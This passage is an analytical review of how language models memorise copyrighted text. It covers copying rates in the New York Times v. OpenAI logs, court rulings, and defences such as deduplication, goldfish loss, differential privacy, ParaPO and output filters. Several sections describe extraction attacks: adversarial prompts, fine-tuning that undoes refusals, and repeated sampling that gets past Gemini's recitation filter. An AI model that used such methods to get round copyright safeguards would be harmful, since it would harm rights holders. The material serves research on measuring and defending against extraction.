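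| News articles, all opening expert reports | 108 million | 68 | about 0.00006% |
| Books, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| Books, the authors' side | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |

The publishers' experts calculated separate rates of between 0.000002 and 0.00011 per cent for their own clients. The two sides therefore largely agree on how much copying the available logs contain, but disagree about whether those logs are representative.

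The counts cover only the works in the lawsuits, so a conversation in which ChatGPT recited a song, or an article from a newspaper that hasn't sued, would count as free of copying. But the experts accepted quite short passages as copying. OpenAI says the longest copies of news articles were 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 passages from books, 12 had at most 32 words, and the other two had 67 and 122. Most of the book passages, and probably most of the news passages, were shorter than the usual research minimum of about 38 words.

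A low rate of copying could mean that ChatGPT rarely complies when people ask for an article, or that people rarely ask. Leaving aside copies that nobody requested, the relationship is

share of conversations with copying = share with a request × share of requests that succeed

If one conversation in 100,000 contained a request for a publisher's text, a copying rate of 0.00012 per cent would mean that 12 per cent of those requests succeeded. If one conversation in 1,000 did, the success rate would be only 0.12 per cent.

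A success rate of 12 per cent would indicate a serious leak, while 0.12 per cent would suggest a fairly effective safeguard. OpenAI argues that people don't use ChatGPT to obtain old news articles and that its models learn to refuse such requests. The overall rate cannot show how much each of these contributes to it. It is good evidence that the publishers' text seldom reached users in the surviving conversations, but poor evidence of how much of that text the models had memorised.

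Users may have requested most of the copied text. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged instances of copying. Users may often have named or quoted the article themselves, although a headline or link in ChatGPT's reply could also have made the source obvious.

Even a very low rate can result in many copies at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models. If a billion people had one conversation each, a rate of 0.00012 per cent would produce about 1,200 copies of the publishers' text. The cases concern seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the rate may be quite different for newer ones.

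### The dispute over the sample

In July 2026, the group of publishers that includes the *Times* filed a motion for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted or replaced a tenth of the 20 million conversations originally selected. They also allege that it destroyed billions of other conversations after the *Times* sued, along with nearly all the logs from its service for software developers. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain substantial copying, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly.

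The replaced conversations alone could hardly change the overall result. To raise OpenAI's count tenfold, from 24 to 240, those roughly 2 million conversations would have had to contain about 216 instances, a rate about 90 times that found in the sample.

The wider deletions are harder to dismiss. They included conversations that users had deleted themselves or held with ChatGPT's history turned off, and people trying to get round a paywall may have been more likely to do either. The developer service also gives customers more control over the model, and the publishers' experts used it for their own extraction tests. The larger set of conversations doesn't solve the problem, because OpenAI has said that the main addition came from the same pool as the sample.

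News Plaintiffs also complain that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT used retrieval (fetched text from the web while answering). Rijo points out that text copied this way looks just like regurgitation but involves no memorisation, since it comes from the web page rather than the model's weights. More retrieval conversations might therefore strengthen the publishers' copyright claims, but they would not be evidence of what the models had memorised.

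Retrieval may have raised the disputed rate. In both the news and the book searches, the rate for the sample of 20 million conversations is about twice the rate for the larger set, and the conversations added to make the larger set contain no retrieval. Differences in how the experts searched could also explain the gap.

Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in September 2026, before the court had decided the sanctions motion. According to PPC Land, the publishers held back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs because that motion was still pending.

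### What deliberate attempts recovered

The New York Times (2023) attached 100 examples of copying by GPT-4 to its original complaint. In each one, GPT-4 received the first part of an article and continued it with long stretches identical to the published text. The examples involved no fine-tuning or prompts with repeated words. They are strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised parts of these articles. Because the newspaper selected the examples, they don't show how many other articles GPT-4 had memorised.

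OpenAI's expert chose articles at random, so the results better represent a typical article. Prompts about 710 articles produced more than 68,000 outputs, none of which contained regurgitated text. The expert then tried over 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 other articles and recovered an average of 2.3 per cent of their text. That average could mean a sentence or so from every article, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the rest.

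According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, models the company had never released and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot change. They obtained partial copies of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works and recovered, on average, under 4.4 per cent of each of those works.

OpenAI presents these percentages as very small, but the *Times* alone lists about 6 million articles. If 2.6 per cent of them were partly extractable, that would be about 157,000. The pattern resembles the results for books, where open-weight models memorised little of most titles but a great deal of a few.

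The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which supplied a passage from a book and asked the model to continue. The longest continuous copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI stresses that this is only 0.62 per cent of the book. That percentage is relevant to whether ChatGPT could replace the book, but the length matters more for memorisation. The copy is about 50 times the usual minimum length, and chance cannot explain it.

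These descriptions of the plaintiffs' tests come from their opponent, and the public versions of the filings black out much of the evidence on both sides.

### How courts have treated ease of extraction

US copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying is transformative (gives the material a new purpose or meaning) and whether it harms the market for the original. In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, one in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which concerned Claude, and the other in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which concerned Llama.

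Extraction played little part in either result. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of authors had compelling evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books, so the judges could rule on training without deciding how much extraction would have changed the outcome.

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* might have struggled to find such evidence. Meta's models had barely memorised *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, after whom the case is named. J. K. Rowling would have had much stronger evidence, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of her first *Harry Potter* book within months of the *Bartz* ruling. Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz* for $1.5 billion in September 2025, so the judge never considered the extraction results as evidence about training.

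The parties in the New York cases have presented a good deal of evidence about extraction, and the court will have to decide which tests matter. Sag (2026), a law professor at Emory University who supports neither side, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by the model's outputs under realistic conditions. Under this approach, the count from real conversations would matter much more than the results of 250 million prompts designed to force copying.

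OpenAI also relies on an earlier case about Google Books, which lets users search scanned books and see short extracts. As PPC Land reports, the company contrasts the publishers' average of 4.4 per cent with the 16 per cent of text that the plaintiffs' experts recovered in the Google case, where an appeals court still found Google's use fair. The comparison works for a typical article but would help a developer much less if its chatbot recited three quarters of a novel in response to a plain request. The 4.4 per cent covers only works from which some text was recovered, so the average across all the works would be lower.

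The publishers mainly argue that OpenAI used their articles for the original purpose of delivering news to readers, which would not be transformative even if ChatGPT never repeated a sentence (summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

The question was still open in November 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals and would soon consider fair use. Axios expected a ruling within months on whether any of the case should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026).

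In November 2025, a Munich court went further than the American judges when it ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, in a case about song lyrics in ChatGPT. It found that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and the lyrics memorised in the model could be infringing copies. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, so the court did not have to decide what would follow if extraction required great effort. The ruling was under appeal, according to a study Ahmed and colleagues published in January 2026.

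The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the courts applied different national laws and memorised lyrics may be much easier to reproduce from a language model than photographs are from an image generator.

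### Whether the weights are a copy

OpenAI told the New York court that a model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining". A few pages later, OpenAI accepted that a model can encode a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data and complete it word for word, though it called this highly atypical. Since both sides accept that models can reproduce some passages, the legal dispute is mostly about what to call such an encoding.

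Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if someone can recover a work from a model's weights, the weights contain a copy of it, much as a compressed file does. On this view, the copy exists as soon as training has encoded the text, whether or not a user ever sees it. Refusals and other safeguards might reduce the harm, but they would not remove the copy.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will take a more practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. They start from the fact that a model may or may not produce a memorised text when someone prompts it. Courts have never had to decide whether storing that possibility is copying under copyright law, and Lemley and Cooper find little help in the statute or earlier cases.

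Lemley and Cooper think this result is likely but consider it unsatisfying as policy, and they suggest changes to the law. They disclose that Lemley has represented the defendants in several AI copyright cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, although he had no clients in July 2026.

No US court had yet ruled on the question when they wrote. Judges had rejected only a broader claim, that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. The Munich ruling is consistent with the prediction, since the lyrics were easy to extract, but it is also consistent with a rule that every memorised text is a copy. A case in which the weights contained a work that was very hard to extract would be a clearer test.

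The choice of rule could make a large difference for *The Da Vinci Code*. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B appear to encode about two thirds of the novel, but the model would reliably produce only about an eighth of it within 100,000 attempts. The model contains a copy of most of the book if encoding is enough, but at most a copy of that eighth if extraction has to be straightforward. Even the eighth might not count, because few people would call 100,000 attempts straightforward.

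Courts would also have to decide whose effort counts. The first *Harry Potter* book seems easy to extract from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which needed only the book's opening and requests to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet yielded more of the book but refused at first, and it is unclear whether a court would consider getting past those refusals straightforward. The fine-tuned commercial models complicate the decision further because the customer supplies the training that makes extraction easy, sometimes for a few dollars.

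Under the practical approach, chat tuning could change whether a model counts as a copy even if it removed nothing from the weights. A base model that readily continues a novel might legally contain a copy, while the assistant built from that model might not. That distinction would be hard to maintain for open-weight models, because anyone can download the assistant and fine-tune it to bring back much of the suppressed text.

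## How well the defences work

Developers can keep text out of a model's weights only by acting before or during pretraining. Later defences mostly change what the model does with text it has already memorised, so fine-tuning might undo them or an unusual prompt might bypass them. Few researchers have tested this.

### Removing repeated text

Repetition causes memorisation, so one precaution is deduplication, which means deleting repeated documents or passages from the training data. The tenfold difference in memorised output described in the first section suggests that this helps a great deal, but it doesn't prevent all memorisation. EleutherAI's Pythia models include versions trained on deduplicated data, and researchers have published lists of the training sequences that these versions still complete exactly. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) drew 20,000 sequences from those lists for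 each of two of these models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights.

A program that looks for identical documents will miss some repetition, such as a poem reprinted with different line breaks or a single web page that lists the same links many times, as one in GPT-2's training data did. Developers also put some repetition back. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), a report on an experimental model, Google sampled some sources more heavily than others, so the same document could enter the training data up to seven times.

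In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on web text plus a few children's stories. Models that saw the stories repeatedly predicted new stories better than models that saw each one once. Strict deduplication can therefore reduce performance somewhat on subjects with little available text.

*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that researchers have overstated the danger of verbatim copying, especially for text that appears fewer than four times in training. If so, imperfect deduplication may be good enough for most documents. But the GPT-2 study, which the paper cites in support, recovered private people's contact details. People also have little control over how many websites copy their details.

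### Pretraining methods that limit memorisation

Developers can also change what the model learns from repeated text. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open Swiss models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained with a method called goldfish loss. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the weights to make every next token more probable. Goldfish loss skips some of the tokens:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

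Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. Apertus skips 2 per cent of tokens on average. A fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which tokens are skipped, so exact repeats of a passage have the same gaps. The model never trains on the skipped tokens in that context and would have to guess them to reproduce the passage.

To test this, the developers added passages from Project Gutenberg books to the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. They then gave the base models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. The overlap stayed at about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for passages the models had never seen. In the larger model, the longest exact match averaged five to seven tokens. Greedy decoding often made the models repeat themselves,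 which could have hidden memorised text, but random sampling gave the same result.

The Apertus test used unseen text as its baseline, not a similar model trained in the ordinary way. The Hubble experiments found that a given number of copies of a text leads to less memorisation in a larger corpus, so some of the protection may have come from the size of Apertus's training corpus, which was 15 trillion tokens.

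Goldfish loss failed on 22 of the 10,672 test passages. All 22 came from canonical works, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear in many versions on the web. Even a different line break changes which tokens the method excludes from the loss, so the model can learn the excluded tokens from other versions and complete the passage. The method is therefore weakest for famous texts with many slightly different copies, which are also among the texts that models are most likely to memorise.

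The developers report little reduction in capability from goldfish loss. A trial model with goldfish loss and several other changes needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than a conventional model to reach the same training loss. However, some of the other changes made training more efficient, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of goldfish loss.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. Suppose that D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one sequence. For any set S of possible trained models, the guarantee is

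P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

For *VaultGemma*, which has 1 billion weights, ε is at most 2 and δ is about one in nine billion. Including a particular sequence in training can therefore make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ. Google tested the model on roughly a million training passages and found no exact or approximate copies in its output, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

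The defence greatly reduced the model's capability. VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Google describes VaultGemma's overall performance as similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

The guarantee also applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated copies as separate. If the training data contain seven copies of a sequence, the limit on their combined influence is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too weak to be useful. Google's test suggests that the model does much better than this worst case, but the guarantee is weakest for repeated text, which most needs protection.

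Ghosal and colleagues tried to confine memorised text to parts of the network that they could later remove. Each training document activates its own selection from a pool of neurons, and repeats of the document activate the same ones. Details specific to the document tend to collect there, while neurons shared by all documents learn general patterns. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the pool after training at least halved the gap between how well the models predicted repeated stories and new ones. They predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model did.

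A developer using this method has to recognise repeats of a document during training. In small-scale tests, the method still worked when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but much less well when half were. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text rather than whether it copied it, and they leave tests against deliberate extraction to future work.

A change in training can also look like a defence when it only changes the form of the copying. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared ordinary pretraining with a version that teaches models to fill gaps in a text. The gap-filling models recovered short or partly matching passages more often, while the ordinary models more often assigned high probability to long exact ones. A test that counted only long exact copies would have made the gap-filling models look safer than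 they were.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Chen and colleagues, whose measurements of ordinary chat tuning appeared earlier, developed a further stage of tuning called ParaPO. They first gave the model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully. Another model then reworded each passage. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation to train the original model to prefer the new wording. If x is the memorised passage and y its paraphrase, the training minimises

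−log σ(β [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(x)/π₀(x))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability before this training, β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more likely relative to the original.

A model trained this way also becomes worse at producing quotations that users want. The researchers therefore made a second version in which the system prompt could allow copying. On average, the prompt allowed it for half of the passages, and the training rewarded the original wording instead. They also mixed in general preference data to protect the model's other abilities.

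The table shows the results for Tulu 3, the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns give the percentage of passages copied, and the third gives the percentage of requested openings that the model recalled. The last two give scores for following instructions.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Web | Books | Quotations | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 1.2 | 28.0 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
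| Original, told not to copy | 16.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| ParaPO with switch, copying discouraged | 7.6 | 0.6 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |
| ParaPO with switch, copying allowed | 16.1 | 0.4 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 34.8 |

The paper's summary combines two results from different settings of the switch: web copying fell from 19.9 to 7.6 per cent, and recall of quotations barely changed. With copying discouraged, the model could no longer recall most of the quotations and followed instructions less well. It still recalled them when copying was allowed, but it then copied web passages about as often as the original model did when only told not to copy. The result for books is less informative because ordinary chat tuning had already reduced copying to 1.2 per cent.

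Changing the system prompt undoes the switch and brings the quotations back, which is evidence that the text remains in the weights. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the model keeps its verbatim memory. Anyone running an open model can write the system prompt, so the switch protects only a service whose operator controls that prompt.

Unlike a refusal, however, ParaPO may make a model less likely to continue a memorised passage, as well as less likely to start one. In creative writing, it reduced long matches with web text but hardly affected short ones. Chen and colleagues speculate that the model learns to stop reproducing a memorised passage after producing some of it. If so, a prompt that merely restores the start of a passage would recover less of it. They did not test whether later fine-tuning would restore the copying.

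### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to forget chosen text. Chen and colleagues tried two such methods on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to make it forget a set of book passages. Copying from those books fell from 15.6 per cent to 0.4 per cent with one method and to zero with the other. Copying of web passages fell only from 33.4 to about 28 per cent, and copying in creative writing barely changed. Unlearning can therefore help when a developer knows which text to remove, but most people whose words a model has memorised will never have their text chosen for removal.

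A model that scores zero may still hold the books in its weights, as the recovery of old books from the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 70B showed. Chen and colleagues did not check whether fine-tuning on other books would bring the unlearned passages back. They note that researchers have had trouble stopping adversaries from recovering hazardous abilities after safety tuning, which is a reason to expect a similar problem with memorised text.

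Ghosal and colleagues give a reason complete removal may be difficult. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, with another 100 stories repeated 128 times, and then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated ones. In a parallel experiment, the repeated text included random strings of tokens. Removing ordinary stories damaged the models' general ability more than removing random strings. The researchers argue that models memorise natural prose partly with the same mechanisms they use to understand language, and they prove that, in a simplified network, training favours this arrangement.

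### Changing the finished model

Yona and colleagues propose a correction for divergence caused by repeated tokens, applied while the model is running. It takes one neuron's normal activation at the second token of the prompt and sets the neuron to that value for all later tokens. The neuron differs between models, so a developer has to find it for each one.

The correction hardly changed the models' test scores. It does more than block one exploit, because it acts on a cause of divergence. But the memorised text stays in the weights, and plain requests and fine-tuning can still extract it. Yona and colleagues did not measure how much leakage their correction prevents, and they say it doesn't fully solve the problem that repeated tokens pose for this kind of network.

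Other methods act on recall more directly. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports that removing redundant attention heads, which are parallel parts of the attention layers, suppresses verbatim recall. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a gate that intervenes at selected points in a text. The gate reduced the reproduction of memorised sequences by 49.0 percentage points but altered 3.34 per cent of correct tokens, or about one in 30. Exact-match tests don't count a copy with even one wrong token, so they could overstate the benefit of either method.

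### Filtering the output

A company that hosts a model can check each response for copied text before sending it. This leaves the model unchanged and works for any prompt, but it doesn't protect open models, which people can run without the check.

Filters also have to recognise altered copies. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) warns in its title against relying on exact matches. If an early Llama model were reciting the "careless people" line from *The Great Gatsby*, a filter that blocked only exact copies of the whole passage would let through a close copy more than half the time.

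A filter that looked for shorter matches would catch more of these copies. If a 50-token passage has one changed token, at least 25 consecutive tokens still match the original. With five changes spread evenly, the longest match may be only eight tokens. A filter that blocked eight-token matches would start to block ordinary writing. Chen and colleagues found that 7.5 per cent of the 11-token sequences in Tulu 3's stories, and 97.4 per cent of the five-token sequences, also occurred in a large public corpus. Checking only against a list of protected works would cause fewer false alarms, but it would protect only the works on the list.

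Google's filter for Gemini has limits, but it kept working after fine-tuning, which a refusal trained into the weights might not have done. When Liu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it often returned an empty response with a notice that it had stopped for "recitation", which named the book and gave the position of the match. This happened with *Sapiens*, *Twilight* and *The Kite Runner*, among others, and lowered some of Gemini's scores.

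The fine-tuned Gemini reproduced many long passages from *Sapiens* despite the filter. Each excerpt had 100 outputs, so text that the filter blocked in one could get through in another. Plain requests also recovered most of a *Harry Potter* book from Gemini, which shows that a long copy can get past the filter.

Liu and colleagues infer from the notices that Google keeps copies of the books in the system that runs the filter. The notices do suggest that Google compares outputs with some record of each book, but that record could be digital fingerprints rather than readable text. When a model is being tested, a blocked response may be evidence of memorisation, and counting it as an ordinary failure to copy would lower the measured amount of memorisation.

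Companies can also limit their fine-tuning services, for example by screening the examples customers upload or checking the customised model's output. Screening alone looks weak, since public-domain novels and harmless factual questions both increased recall in the experiments described earlier. Checking the output doesn't require recognising suspicious examples, but like any other filter, it can miss altered copies.

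### Testing the base model

A test of the finished chatbot measures the model and its defences together, so a low score on that test alone may give little warning of what training data fine-tuning could expose. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B at each stage, the base model's high scores were a much better guide to that risk than the chat model's low scores. Developers can also test the base model before they release anything, while they still have time to change the training data.

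The case for filtering pretraining data is strongest for open models. *Apertus* assumes that users can reverse any safety tuning by training the model further, so its developers concentrated on the pretraining data, removing personal information and material from websites that had opted out of AI training.

The main objection to testing the base model is that users don't interact with it. Chat tuning, system prompts and filters all affect what users see, and the logs in the New York cases contain few copies even though OpenAI's models have memorised a lot of text. A high base-model score would therefore be a poor predictor of copying in ordinary conversations. A base-model test also can't find text that the model first saw during chat tuning, such as the document on Claude's character.

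This reply is a convincing argument for testing the finished product too, but testing the base model is still useful because it shows how much memorised text a failed defence could expose. This matters most when people can download the weights or fine-tune the model, and less for a closed chatbot that allows neither. Developers could learn more by testing the same passages on the base model, the chat model without its filters and the complete product. Comparing the amount of copying at each stage would show which defence reduced it.

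### What developers report

Several developers publish memorisation tests with their models, but the tests differ. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions earlier audits by Google and Meta.

| Report | Text tested | What counts as a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | A large sample of training data | The next 50 tokens, exactly or with up to 10 per cent edits | Lower rates than earlier Google models |
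| VaultGemma | About a million training passages | The same | None found |
| Apertus | Book passages added up to 128 times | Overlap with the next 500 tokens | Same as for unseen text on average, with 22 exceptions |

The tests of Apertus and VaultGemma used base models. The memorisation section of the Gemma 3 report doesn't specify whether Google tested the base or chat-tuned versions. The two could give very different results, as the completion tests on ChatGPT showed.

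Reporting near copies is a clear improvement on reporting only exact ones. In Gemma 3, approximate memorisation was about 24 times as common as exact memorisation, but a similar allowance for edits raised the rate for OLMo 2 32B less than threefold. Whatever reduced exact copying in Gemma 3 seems to have done much less to prevent near copies. Google also searched the memorised outputs for personal information and found none, even with a tool that it expects to produce many false alarms.

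*Gemma 2* (2024) broke memorisation rates down by source of data, while Gemma 3's report gives only overall rates. Both reports define memorisation in a way that avoids saying that the model contains a copy of the text, which is the point in dispute in the copyright cases.

An overall rate is weak evidence about any particular book. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens. If Google had sampled a million 100-token passages evenly from all of it, the chance of including any passage from one copy of a 100,000-token novel would have been below 1 per cent. With 100 copies in the data, the expected number of passages from the novel would still have been less than one. A developer could therefore report a very low rate without testing any part of a book that the model can recite.
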